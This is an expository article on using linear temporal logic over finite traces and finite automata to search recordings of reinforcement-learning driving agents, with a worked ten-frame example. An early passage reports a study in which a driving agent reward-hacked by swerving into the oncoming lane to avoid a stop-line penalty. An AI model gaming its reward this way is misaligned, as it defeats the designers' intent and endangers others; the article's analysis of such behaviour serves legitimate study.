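# Temporal-logic queries for finding and explaining the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents

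## Agents, episodes and traces

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as how to drive a simulated car on a motorway. After training, its behaviour is usually encoded in the weights of a neural network, which nobody can read as a list of rules, so people run the agent and watch what it does. Temporal-logic queries let them search recordings of these runs. The user describes a stretch of behaviour, such as "starts in Lane 1 behind a car and ends in Lane 3". A program translates the description into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and an algorithm returns the stretches of recording that satisfy the formula.

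People need such a search because they have only minutes to watch recordings that run to hours. In HighwayEnv, a small motorway simulator, one run lasts up to 40 seconds by default (Farama Foundation, *Highway*), so a thousand full-length runs make about eleven hours of driving. Larger simulators produce far more. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving agents on 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving at ten steps per second. They put the speed of current simulators at 300,000 to 20 million steps per second on one consumer graphics card. Even the lower speed produces more than eight hours of driving per second of computing.

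*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) illustrates how much work it takes to inspect behaviour by eye. The researchers trained two driving agents, one on 57 and one on 630 years of simulated experience, and watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations and 110 red-light violations. They attributed about 84% of the red-light cases to a mismatch between their training environment and the benchmark over what counts as running a light. In the remaining 16%, some eighteen recordings, the agent had found a loophole. The training penalty applied to a stop line that spanned only the lane entering the junction, so the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove round the line. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. The researchers could not have distinguished the loophole from the mismatch by counting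 violations alone. The benchmark had already identified these violations, but to test other traffic rules, such as turning from the correct lane, the researchers had to build scenarios and judge the driving by hand. Because of the effort involved, they ran those tests on only one of the two agents.

So a person or an algorithm has to choose what the viewer sees. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes watching whole runs as burdensome and mostly uninformative, and therefore sets a limit, such as a maximum video length. In a policy summary, an algorithm chooses what to show within that limit, whereas with a query the viewer chooses.

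### The agent and its environment

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop between an agent and an external environment. The agent picks an action, the environment responds with an observation, and the agent uses that to pick its next action. Each action in a given situation has a numerical reward, which measures how well the agent is doing. The goal of training is to find behaviour that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

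The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four main parts:

- a set S of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function Tr, where Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R.

"Markov" means that the transition function's probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) adds a horizon, which is the number of steps after which a run stops, and a probability distribution over initial states.

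In HighwayEnv's default form, for example, the agent receives the state as a table with one row for its own car and one for each of several nearby cars. Farama Foundation's *Observations* lists the main columns as position along the road (x), position across it (y), and speed in each direction. The agent has five actions: move one lane left, move one lane right, go faster, go slower, or do nothing. The default reward weights are 0.4 for high speed, 0.1 for keeping to the right-hand lanes, −1 for a collision and 0 for changing lanes. The reward therefore does not specify when or how the agent changes lanes, and a person can find that out only from its behaviour.

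A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. In Bacchiani's definition, the policy may be random, giving each action a probability. The simpler definition, which suits most of the work on queries, treats the policy as a function π from states to actions, so the agent always takes the same action in the same state. In recent work, π is usually a trained neural network.

An episode is one complete run of the agent in its environment. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that many simulators share, in which a "reset" command puts the environment into an initial state and each "step" command carries out one action and returns the next observation and reward. An episode can end by termination, which depends on the environment's state, as when the car crashes, or by truncation, when a time limit stops a run that could have continued.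 HighwayEnv episodes end at a crash or at the time limit, so a recording can stop in the middle of a manoeuvre.

Episodes differ even when the policy is fixed. The Farama Foundation code for the simulator places the other cars at random and varies how they drive, so a single episode shows the agent in only the situations that arose. A searchable record therefore requires many episodes.

The level of detail in a recording depends on how often it saves a frame. The highway agent makes one decision a second by default, and a standard recording keeps one video frame per decision. According to Farama Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the simulation typically runs for fifteen frames per decision. A full 40-second episode therefore yields about forty video frames, and none of them shows an event that begins and ends between two decisions.

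### What the search needs to know

The main system for querying recordings in this way is ASQ-IT, which Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) first described. Users must be able to run the agent in a simulator and save the states it passes through, but they don't need to know the transition probabilities, the reward function or the inner workings of the policy. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2024) treat all three as black boxes in their later, fuller account, although the policies in their experiments are neural networks that they trained themselves.

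This assumption is realistic for a driving simulator, where the transition probabilities are implicit in the program code. It also limits the search to recorded behaviour, whereas Bacchiani works with MDPs small enough that the exact probability of a policy satisfying a formula can be computed.

The search requires saved states, meaning positions and speeds, and uses the video only to show the result. Someone who has only camera footage of an agent would first need another program to extract the positions and speeds from it.

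### From states to traces

In pilot studies, Amitai and colleagues found it infeasible for users to specify behaviour directly on states, for example by giving a car's x- and y-coordinates. Their users instead work with predicates, which are yes-or-no properties of a single state, such as "the car is in Lane 1". Formally, a predicate is a function p that takes a state s and returns True or False. In ASQ-IT, a domain expert chooses the set P of available predicates and supplies the code that computes them, so nobody has to label frames by hand.

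The code can be short. For "in Lane 2", the expert fixes a range of y-values that make up Lane 2 and checks whether the agent's y-value falls within it. For "behind another car", the code compares the agent's x-value with the x-values of the other cars in the same lane. Take three rows from the example table in the simulator's documentation:

| Car | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| agent | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| vehicle 1 | −10.0 | 4.0 |
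| vehicle 2 | 13.0 | 8.0 |

Suppose that Lane 2 covers the y-values from 2 to 6 and that traffic moves towards larger x. The agent is then in Lane 2, so "in Lane 2" is true. Vehicle 1 is in the same lane but fifteen metres behind the agent, and vehicle 2 is eight metres ahead in another lane. If Lane 2 contains no cars besides the agent and vehicle 1, "behind another car" is false.

P(s) is the set of predicates that are true in state s. In the example, P(s) contains only "in Lane 2". A predicate missing from the set is false, so P(s) also shows that the agent is not behind a car. If none of the chosen predicates is true, P(s) is the empty set, which is still a valid description of the state.

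Replacing a state by P(s) discards most of the information in the state, including speed and the distance to the car in front. The rule for "behind" that Amitai and colleagues describe has no distance threshold, so tailgating and following at a comfortable gap give the same set. A query can refer only to what the sets contain, so refining the logic cannot recover differences that are lost when states are converted to predicates.

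Predicates can also describe the agent's own actions. For Frogger, an Atari game in which a frog crosses a road and a river, Amitai and colleagues include predicates for the action the agent chooses, such as "action up". These are still properties of a single state because their policy is a function, so the state determines the action. Predicates may also concern things that the agent cannot observe. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018), which proposes attaching logical rules to a learning agent from outside, derives a sequence of agent states and a sequence of true properties from the same run of the world. The properties can depend on features missing from the agent's own state. A description that uses such properties shows the viewer what happened around the agent, but not whether the agent could have reacted to it.

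Applying P to each state of an episode in order gives the episode's trace, the finite sequence of sets P(s₁), P(s₂), …, P(sₙ). Amitai and colleagues also use "trace" for the sequence of states, and their first paper distinguishes a "concrete" trace of states from an "abstract" trace of sets. Bacchiani uses the word only for the sequence of sets. This narrower sense is more useful for temporal logic because the sets alone determine whether a formula is true.

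### Clips, and a ten-frame log

A clip is a contiguous stretch of a recorded run, from frame k to a later frame ℓ, which the user sees as video. Its trace, called a sub-trace, is the matching stretch of the episode's trace, P(sₖ), …, P(s_ℓ).

What a description means depends on whether it applies to an episode or a clip. Bacchiani checks a formula against a whole episode, starting at its first position, because the formula is a specification that the entire run has to meet. In a search, the description only has to fit the clip and may be false of the episode that contains it. For example, a clip can begin in Lane 1 even if its episode begins in Lane 3.

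The number of frames also affects the amount of work. A recording of n frames contains n(n − 1)/2 clips of two frames or more, so a forty-frame episode has 780. Sisask and colleagues simulate driving in steps of a tenth of a second, which gives a 40-second episode about 400 frames and 79,800 clips. That is too many for a person to watch, and a program that tested each clip separately would waste most of its computation on overlapping stretches.

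A small invented log illustrates how descriptions relate to clips. The road has three lanes. The predicates L1, L2 and L3 indicate which lane the agent is in, and B means that it is behind another car.

| Frame | True predicates | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {L1} | Lane 1, no car ahead in the lane |
| 2 | {L1, B} | Lane 1, behind a car |
| 3 | {L1, B} | Lane 1, behind a car |
| 4 | {L2, B} | Lane 2, behind a car |
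| 5 | {L3} | Lane 3, no car ahead in the lane |
| 6 | {L2} | Lane 2, no car ahead in the lane |
| 7 | {L1} | Lane 1, no car ahead in the lane |
| 8 | {L1, B} | Lane 1, behind a car |
| 9 | {L2} | Lane 2, no car ahead in the lane |
| 10 | {L3} | Lane 3, no car ahead in the lane |

The middle column, read from top to bottom, is the trace. Four predicates allow sixteen sets, but only six can occur on this road because the agent is always in exactly one of the three lanes.

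Suppose a user wants to see the agent drive "from Lane 1 to Lane 3". Read literally, this matches every clip that starts in Lane 1 and ends in Lane 3. Eight of the log's 45 clips match: frames 1–5, 2–5, 3–5, 1–10, 2–10, 3–10, 7–10 and 8–10. But the agent crosses to Lane 3 only twice, arriving at frame 5 and again at frame 10. Most of the eight clips show one of these crossings with extra driving before it. Clip 1–10 contains both crossings and the return trip between them.

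Now suppose that the user wants the same thing "while staying behind a car". This phrase can be read in two ways, and a program that searches the log must use one of them. If the agent must be behind a car in every frame of the clip, no clip in the log fits, because B is false in frames 5 and 10, the only frames in Lane 3. If it must be behind a car in every frame before the last, clips 2–5 and 3–5 fit, but clip 8–10 still fails because B is false in frame 9.

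## Linear temporal logic on finite traces, from 1977 to 2013

On the ten-frame log, the phrase "while staying behind a car" had two readings, which matched different clips. A formula of temporal logic has only one reading, because the logic defines whether it is true of any given trace. The original logic dates from 1977 and was meant for programs that never stop. The version that suits recordings came much later.

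### A logic for programs that never stop

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, sought a way to prove that programs behave correctly. Classical proof methods dealt with programs that read an input, compute a result and finish, so they defined correctness as a relation between input and output. This definition does not fit an operating system, for which halting is "rather an abnormal situation". An operating system is correct if it responds properly for as long as it runs. For instance, whenever a program requests a resource, the system must eventually grant it.

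Pnueli's logic had two temporal operators. F p means that p is true now or at some later moment, and G p means that p is true now and at every later moment. The rule about resources becomes G(request → F grant). Pnueli adapted a small system from the tense logic of Rescher and Urquhart. He chose this over putting explicit clock times into the formulas, which he thought too powerful for the purpose because it hides which properties of time a proof needs. He meant the logic to cover any system that evolves in discrete steps, and his examples include robot-driving programs.

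Pnueli co-wrote a report on modal logic that added an operator for "next". The logic now known as linear temporal logic, or LTL, also has an operator for "until". "Linear" means a formula describes a single sequence of moments rather than a tree of possible futures. Pnueli received the 1996 Turing Award for this work, according to a memorial tribute from National Academies Press.

When Pnueli turned to systems with finitely many states, he assumed that none of them was a halting state, so he considered only infinite runs. Infinite traces became the standard setting for LTL. But recorded episodes, plans and completed business processes all end. Researchers in planning and process modelling used LTL formulas for such finite sequences anyway. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) remarked that AI researchers had rarely discussed what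 difference finite traces make. They took the finite version from earlier work, named it LTLf, and worked out what it can and cannot express. Both Amitai and colleagues and Bacchiani use LTLf for reinforcement-learning agents, whose runs end.

### Syntax and semantics

An LTLf formula starts from predicates, such as L1 ("in Lane 1") or B ("behind another car"), and combines them by this grammar:

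φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is any predicate, ¬ is "not", ∧ is "and", X is "next" and U is "until". The other operators are shorthand. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) come from ¬ and ∧ in the usual way, F φ ("eventually φ") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F¬φ. De Giacomo and Vardi write X, F and G as a circle, a diamond and a square, but many later papers use the letters.

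A formula is true or false at a position in a trace. For a trace with n positions, numbered from 1 as in the log, the rules are:

- p is true at position i if p belongs to the set at position i.
- ¬φ is true at i if φ is false at i.
- φ ∧ ψ is true at i if φ and ψ are both true at i.
- X φ is true at i if i < n and φ is true at i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some position j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every position k with i ≤ k < j.

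So F φ is true at i if φ is true at at least one position from i to n, and G φ is true at i if φ is true at all of them. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 1. The formula L1 on its own therefore fits every clip that starts in Lane 1, whatever happens afterwards.

(Readers who go to the 2013 paper should trust its formal rule for until. The English sentence that introduces the operator has the two sides the wrong way round.)

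The table gives the value of four formulas at every frame of the log.

| Frame | True predicates | X B | B U L3 | F L2 | G ¬B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {L1} | true | false | true | false |
| 2 | {L1, B} | true | true | true | false |
| 3 | {L1, B} | true | true | true | false |
| 4 | {L2, B} | false | true | true | false |
| 5 | {L3} | false | true | true | false |
| 6 | {L2} | false | false | true | false |
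| 7 | {L1} | true | false | true | false |
| 8 | {L1, B} | false | false | true | false |
| 9 | {L2} | false | false | true | true |
| 10 | {L3} | false | true | false | true |

X B is true exactly one frame before each frame in which the agent is behind a car. F L2 stays true through the agent's last frame in Lane 2, and G ¬B becomes true after its last frame behind a car. An episode satisfies a formula if the formula is true at frame 1, so this episode satisfies X B and F L2 but not the other two.

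The until formula B U L3 is true in frames 2, 3 and 4 because the agent stays behind a car until it reaches Lane 3. It is also true in frames 5 and 10, where the agent is already in Lane 3 and is not behind anything, because the left-hand side never has to be true if the right-hand side is true now. The right-hand side does have to come true at some point, though. The clip of frames 2–4 does not satisfy B U L3, even though the agent is behind a car throughout, because the clip ends before the agent reaches Lane 3.

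*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent rule for until that never looks more than one step ahead: φ U ψ is true at i if either ψ is true at i, or i < n, φ is true at i and φ U ψ is true at i + 1. With this rule one can fill in the until column from the bottom. Frame 10 is true because of L3. Frame 9 is false because it has neither L3 nor B. Frame 8 has B, but it is false because frame 9 is false. Frame 5 is true because of L3, and frames 4, 3 and 2 are true because each has B and the next frame is true. Frame 1 has neither predicate, so it is false.

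Operators can also be nested. F(L3 ∧ F L1) is true of a trace in which the agent visits Lane 3 and later Lane 1, as it does in frames 5 and 7. G(B → F L3), which has the same form as Pnueli's rule for resources, means that whenever the agent is behind a car, it is in Lane 3 then or later. The whole log satisfies this formula, but the clip of frames 1–8 does not, because the agent is behind a car in frame 8 and the clip ends before it reaches Lane 3. The clip of frames 6–7 satisfies the formula only because the agent is never behind a car in those frames, which is called vacuous satisfaction.

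### What changes when the trace ends

The rule for next includes the condition i < n, which infinite traces don't need because every position has a successor. On a finite trace, this condition makes X φ false at the last position, whatever φ is. In frame 10 of the log, both X B and X ¬B are false. So "it is not the case that B comes next" and "not-B comes next" are different statements on finite traces, though they are equivalent in ordinary LTL.

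LTLf therefore also has a weak next operator, which is short for ¬X¬φ and which Winkler and colleagues write as X_w φ. It is true at i if i is the last position or φ is true at i + 1. The ordinary X is then the "strong" next, which means that there is a next position and φ is true there.

The choice between strong next (X) and weak next (X_w) can decide whether a recording passes. For example, a rule could require that whenever the agent is in Lane 3, it moves to Lane 2 in the next frame. Frames 5 and 6 comply, but frame 10, the last, is in Lane 3, so the log violates G(L3 → X L2) and satisfies G(L3 → X_w L2). With strong next, an agent can therefore fail only because the time limit cut the recording short. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a delivery robot must charge in the step after its battery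 runs low, G(low → X charge). In one of the paper's traces, the battery is low at the final step, which is enough to explain the violation because no change to the rest of the trace could undo it.

Strong next also gives the logic a way to refer to the end. X true is true wherever another step follows, so ¬X true is true only at the last position. De Giacomo and Vardi abbreviate it as Last. With Last, the descriptions from the log become formulas:

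- "From Lane 1 to Lane 3" is L1 ∧ F(Last ∧ L3), which fits the eight clips found earlier.
- "Behind a car in every frame" adds G B, and no clip fits.
- "Behind a car in every frame before the last" is L1 ∧ (B U (L3 ∧ Last)), which fits clips 2–5 and 3–5.

If the user omits Last and writes L1 ∧ (B U L3), twelve clips match instead of two. This formula places no condition on what follows the first arrival in Lane 3, so it matches every clip that starts in frame 2 or 3 and ends in frame 5 or later.

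Bacchiani says that finiteness matters in only one place in the definition, the condition on next, and that F and G inherit the boundary from it. This greatly changes what some formulas mean. On an infinite trace, F G p means that p is always true from some moment on, and G F p means that p is true infinitely often. These are different properties, and people who verify operating systems need both. On a finite trace, De Giacomo and Vardi point out, both formulas mean only that p is true at the last step. If it is, then G p is true there, so F G p is true at the start. G F p is also true, because the last step can be reached from every position. If p is false at the last step, both formulas are false.

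A user who wants to see the agent "eventually settle in Lane 3" might well write F G L3. The log satisfies this formula, although the agent is in Lane 3 for only two of the ten frames and returns to it only in the last one. If "settle" means spending at least the last three frames in the lane, the formula is F(G L3 ∧ X X true), where X X true means that at least two more frames follow. The log does not satisfy this second formula.

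### The warning of 2014

A year after the paper on LTLf, *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) examined how researchers had been handling finite traces without distinguishing them from infinite ones. One common method was to add a special event, "end", which repeats forever after the last real step while all other predicates are false, and then to interpret the formula as ordinary LTL. This does not always give the right answer, though the literature had assumed that it did.

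They call a formula insensitive to infiniteness if every finite trace satisfies it exactly when the same trace, followed by "end" for ever, satisfies it under the infinite reading. They reduced testing for this property to a check that existing LTL software can carry out, and ran it on Declare, a widely used set of patterns for describing business processes. Seventeen of the eighteen patterns in their list passed.

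The pattern that failed forbids task b directly after task a. Its core is the formula G(a → X ¬b). On a one-step trace in which a happens, the formula is false, because strong next is false at the end. If "end" follows for ever, the formula is true, because the step after a is not b. The finite reading thus slips in an extra rule, that a may never be the final task, which nobody had intended and which no informal description of the pattern mentions. Weak next repairs it: G(a → X_w ¬b). (The paper prints the pattern with an equivalence sign in place of the arrow, which would in addition force b to follow every step without a.)

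De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that one reason the confusion survived so long is that seventeen of the eighteen Declare patterns are insensitive to it. This is less reassuring for recordings of agents, because the Declare patterns concern tasks, which naturally stop happening once a process is over, while predicates such as "in Lane 1" describe states, and a car is always in some lane. Even the plain formula G p is sensitive, as De Giacomo and colleagues note. For example, the clip of frames 2–4 satisfies G B, but it does not when followed by "end" for ever, because B is false in the added steps.

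A second example concerns formulas that no finite trace can satisfy. Suppose that the agent visits Lane 1 at some point, that a visit to Lane 3 follows every visit to Lane 1, and that a visit to Lane 1 follows every visit to Lane 3:

F L1 ∧ G(L1 → F L3) ∧ G(L3 → F L1)

An agent that moves back and forth between the two lanes forever satisfies this formula. No finite recording can, because the last lane visited would have to be followed by a visit to the other. The formula passes the insensitivity test, so the "end" device handles it properly. A different mistake applies here, which the paper reports finding in published planning work. That work builds the automaton for infinite traces and then changes only its acceptance condition.

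### What LTLf can and cannot express

De Giacomo and Vardi measure the logic against two older formalisms. One is first-order logic over finite sequences, in which formulas speak of positions, of their order and of the predicates true at each, and may use "for some position" and "for every position". The translation from LTLf follows the semantic rules almost word for word. B U L3 at position x becomes

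∃y (x ≤ y ≤ last ∧ L3(y) ∧ ∀z (x ≤ z < y → B(z)))

The opposite direction is much harder to prove. Any property of finite traces that first-order logic can define also has an LTLf formula whose only temporal operators are X and U. This follows from results of Kamp in 1968 and of Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi in 1980.

LTLf can also be compared with regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. Regular expressions combine smaller patterns using choice, sequence and the star, which stands for any number of repetitions. LTLf can express exactly the same properties as star-free expressions, which have complement ("every trace that does not fit") in place of the star. Many patterns that use the star can be rewritten without it. For example, "p at every step" can be written as a repetition of p or as the complement of "anything, then a step without p, then anything".

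Other uses have no equivalent in LTLf. Because LTLf cannot track whether a step is odd or even, it cannot express that a trace has even length, or that B is true at every even step while the odd steps are free. The formula X_w B ∧ G(B → X_w X_w B) is too strict for the second property. It requires B at step 2 and again two steps after any step where B is true, including odd steps. A trace with B at steps 2, 3, 4 and 6 but not at step 5 therefore has the property but fails the formula.

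For clips of bounded length, the gap is only a matter of convenience. In a recording of at most forty frames, "B at every even step" can be written as a conjunction of twenty formulas, each with enough weak next operators before B to reach one of the even steps. It is also hard to think of a question about driving that depends on whether a frame is even-numbered.

De Giacomo and Vardi proposed linear dynamic logic on finite traces, LDLf, to express properties that LTLf cannot. Its operators contain regular expressions. ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace starting now matches the expression ρ and ends at a position where φ is true, and [ρ]φ means that φ is true at the end of every such stretch. For example, "B at every even step" is written [true; (true; true)\*] B. The expression moves one step forward from step 1 and then any number of pairs of steps, and B must be true wherever this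 leads. LDLf can express everything that regular expressions and finite automata can. Deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete for both logics, so the extra expressive power does not move this problem into a harder complexity class. PSPACE-complete means, roughly, that the problem can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and that no problem solvable within such a bound is harder.

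### Safety and co-safety

Some formulas can be decided before the trace ends. Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières define the two main kinds for finite traces in *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries*. A formula is a safety formula if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, an opening stretch whose every continuation also violates the formula. Their example is G safe, for an agent that should keep away from cliffs. Once the agent has stood next to a cliff, it has violated the formula, whatever it does later. A formula is a co-safety formula if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, whose every continuation also satisfies the formula. Their example is F goal. On the highway, G ¬B ("never behind a car") is a safety formula and F L3 is a co-safety formula. Negating a formula of one kind gives a formula of the other.

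Winkler and colleagues use four verdicts to show the difference while a run is still going on: currently satisfied, permanently satisfied, currently violated and permanently violated. On the log, G ¬B is currently satisfied after frame 1 and permanently violated from frame 2. F L3 is currently violated up to frame 4 and permanently satisfied from frame 5.

"Ends in Lane 3", or F(Last ∧ L3), never gets a permanent verdict, because one more frame could always change it. It is violated up to frame 4, satisfied at frame 5, violated from frame 6 to frame 9 and satisfied again at frame 10. It is neither a safety nor a co-safety formula, and the same is true of "from Lane 1 to Lane 3", probably the most natural query for a motorway recording. This doesn't affect searches, because each clip has a fixed end, but it matters for methods that reward or penalise an agent during a run. Lequen and colleagues,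 who train modified versions of a policy to suit a user's wishes, accept only safety and co-safety formulas.

One can often recognise safety and co-safety properties by the form of their formulas, once all negations have been pushed inwards until they stand directly in front of predicates. This requires one more operator, release, where φ R ψ is short for ¬(¬φ U ¬ψ) and means that ψ stays true up to and including the first step at which φ is true, or to the end if φ never is. G ψ is the special case false R ψ. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022) proved in *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* that, on finite traces, the formulas in this form whose only temporal operators are release and weak next express exactly the safety properties of LTLf, and those with only until and strong next express exactly the co-safety properties.

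On finite traces, the safety fragment can use only weak next (X_w), and the co-safety fragment only strong next (X). A one-frame trace violates X B but satisfies it once a second frame with B is added, so X B is not a safety formula. The same one-frame trace satisfies X_w B but violates it once a second frame without B is added, so X_w B is not a co-safety formula. On infinite traces, strong and weak next are equivalent, so both fragments may use either.

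## Turning a formula into an automaton

To search a recording without testing each clip separately, a program has to read it frame by frame and check after each one whether the frames read so far fit the query. A finite automaton can do this, and every LTLf formula can be converted into one.

### States, letters and runs

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, has five parts:

- a finite set Q of states;
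- an alphabet Σ, the set of letters that it can read;
- a start state q0;
- a transition function δ, which gives the next state δ(q, σ) for each state q and letter σ;
- a set Acc of accepting states.

For traces, a letter is a set of predicates such as {L1, B}, so the four predicates of the log give sixteen letters. The DFA starts in q0, reads the trace one letter at a time and moves to the state that δ gives. It accepts the trace if it ends in an accepting state. Each frame takes one step, however long the recording is, because the DFA keeps only its current state from one frame to the next.

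In a nondeterministic finite automaton, or NFA, a state can have several next states for the same letter, or none. The NFA accepts a trace if at least one choice of next states leads to an accepting state after the last letter. A program that runs an NFA keeps the set of states the NFA could be in. The subset construction turns the NFA into a DFA by treating each such set as a single state. An NFA with n states has 2^n sets of states, so the DFA can be much larger.

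Amitai and colleagues allow a DFA to have no transition for some letters, and the DFA rejects if it needs a missing transition. *Compositional Approach to Translate LTLf/LDLf into Deterministic Finite Automata* (De Giacomo and Favorito, 2021) requires a transition for every letter, so its DFAs may need a sink, which is a rejecting state that the automaton never leaves.

### Progression

One way to find the states of a DFA is progression, which rewrites the formula after each frame into a condition on the rest of the trace. Bacchus and Kabanza developed the method for planning, and Winkler and colleagues adapt it to LTLf. Suppose that w is the set of predicates true in the current frame and that more frames follow. The rules are:

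- p becomes true if p is in w, and false otherwise. For ¬p it is the other way round.
- φ ∧ ψ and φ ∨ ψ keep their connective, and the rules apply to each side.
- X φ and X_w φ become φ.
- F ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ F ψ, where ψ′ is the result of rewriting ψ.
- G ψ becomes ψ′ ∧ G ψ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)).

At the last frame, X φ becomes false and X_w φ becomes true, while F ψ, G ψ and φ U ψ all become ψ′. The result is then always true or false, which says whether the trace satisfies the formula. (Winkler and colleagues print the rule for release with its two sides swapped, which would turn every formula G ψ into false at the first frame.)

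For example, the clip of frames 2–5 satisfies B U L3. In frames 2, 3 and 4 the agent is behind a car and not in Lane 3, so the formula becomes false ∨ (true ∧ (B U L3)), which simplifies to B U L3. In frame 5 the agent is in Lane 3, so the formula becomes true. If the clip started at frame 1, where neither predicate is true, the formula would become false immediately.

The rewritten formulas combine pieces of the original using "and", "or" and "not". After simplification, only finitely many are distinct, and these become the states of the DFA. Bacchiani uses the same formulas without building the DFA first, by pairing each one with the current state of the environment.

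### The DFA for "from Lane 1 to Lane 3"

Amitai and colleagues write this query as L1 ∧ F G L3, which on finite traces is equivalent to the earlier L1 ∧ F(Last ∧ L3). The agent is always in exactly one lane and B does not appear in the query, so there are only three cases to consider in each state.

The start state q0 represents the whole formula. If the first frame is in Lane 2 or Lane 3, L1 becomes false, which makes the whole formula false. No later frame can change this, so the DFA goes to the sink. If the first frame is in Lane 1, L1 becomes true and F G L3 remains.

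From then on, a frame in Lane 1 or Lane 2 leaves F G L3 unchanged. A frame in Lane 3 turns it into G L3 ∨ F G L3, which means that the agent either stays in Lane 3 from the next frame on or settles there later. Since G L3 implies F G L3, this simplifies back to F G L3.

So the remainder is the same after every frame, but the clip satisfies the formula only if its last frame is in Lane 3. The DFA for F G L3 therefore needs two states: a waiting state q1, and an accepting state q2 for when the last frame was in Lane 3. *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the duplicate by marking transitions as accepting instead of states.

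| State | Remaining formula | Accepting | Lane 1 | Lane 2 | Lane 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | L1 ∧ F G L3 | no | q1 | sink | sink |
| q1 | F G L3 | no | q1 | q1 | q2 |
| q2 | F G L3 | yes | q1 | q1 | q2 |
| sink | false | no | sink | sink | sink |

The last three columns give the next state. If the lanes could overlap, a single frame with both L1 and L3 would satisfy the query, and q0 would need a transition directly to q2.

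Frames 3 to 5 of the log are {L1, B}, {L2, B} and {L3}. On these frames, the DFA goes from q0 to q1, stays in q1, then moves to q2, so it accepts the clip. When run on the whole log, it is in q2 after frames 5 and 10 and in q1 after every other frame. One run from frame 1 therefore finds both matches that begin there, 1–5 and 1–10.

The DFA also gives the four verdicts for an unfinished run. Winkler and colleagues get them by checking which states the automaton can still reach. In an accepting state, the formula is permanently satisfied if every state reachable from it is accepting, and currently satisfied otherwise. In a rejecting state, the formula is permanently violated if no state reachable from it is accepting, and currently violated otherwise. Here q1 means currently violated, q2 currently satisfied and the sink permanently violated. Lequen and colleagues use a similar check to recognise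 safety and co-safety formulas before turning the DFAs into rewards.

### Matches that begin anywhere

This DFA tests only clips that begin at the frame where it starts. For a query φ, the formula F φ is true of a stretch of recording when some suffix of it (a closing part of any length) satisfies φ. Amitai and colleagues feed the recording to an automaton for F φ until it accepts, which happens at the frame where a match ends.

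For "from Lane 1 to Lane 3", three states suffice:

- s0: the agent has not been in Lane 1 yet.
- s1: the agent has been in Lane 1 and is not in Lane 3 now.
- s2: the agent has been in Lane 1 and is in Lane 3 now. This state accepts.

A frame in Lane 1 leads from s0 to s1, and any other frame leaves the automaton in s0. From s1 or s2, a frame in Lane 3 leads to s2, and any other frame leads to s1. There is no sink, because a match can always begin later.

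An NFA needs no new states. Adding a loop on every letter to the start state q0 of the query's automaton lets the NFA stay there for any number of frames before the match begins. This works for every automaton whose start state is not accepting. In an accepting run, whatever the NFA reads after its last use of the loop is a suffix that the original automaton accepts.

Ignoring the sink, the set of states the NFA could be in starts as {q0}. On the log, the set is {q0, q1} after each of frames 1 to 4 and {q0, q2} after frame 5, so the NFA accepts at frame 5. The set is {q0, q1} again after each of frames 6 to 9 and {q0, q2} after frame 10. The only sets that can arise are {q0}, {q0, q1} and {q0, q2}, which correspond to s0, s1 and s2, so the subset construction gives the same three-state DFA.

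Neither automaton shows where the match began. At frame 5, the clips 1–5, 2–5 and 3–5 all match, and all correspond to the same state, q2. ASQ-IT finds the first frame with a second, backward pass.

### How large the automaton can get

Suppose a formula has m subformulas, including itself. Each state of an NFA can be a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace has to satisfy, which takes about 2^m states. At each "or", the NFA follows one side. A DFA has to follow both sides at once, which can take 2^(2^m) states. Duret-Lutz and colleagues prove this second bound for the number of different remainders. The query L1 ∧ F G L3 has five subformulas (L1, L3, G L3, F G L3 and the whole query), so its bound is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, but it has only three different remainders.

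Some formulas do cause a double exponential, even ones that a person might plausibly ask about. For example, a user may want clips in which the agent ends up in a situation it has already been in:

F(X true ∧ (L1 ↔ F G L1) ∧ (L2 ↔ F G L2) ∧ (L3 ↔ F G L3) ∧ (B ↔ F G B))

Here ↔ means "if and only if". The formula is true when, at some frame before the last, each predicate has the same value as in the last frame. An NFA can guess which earlier frame this is, store its set of true predicates and compare it with the final set. That takes one state for each possible set, plus a start state and an accepting state. A DFA has to record which sets have occurred so far, since any of them might return at the end. With n predicates there are 2^n sets, and so 2^(2^n) possible records. Four predicates give 65,536 possible records, or 64 on this road, where only six sets can occur. For ten predicates the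 number has more than 300 digits, although each new predicate adds only one short clause to the formula.

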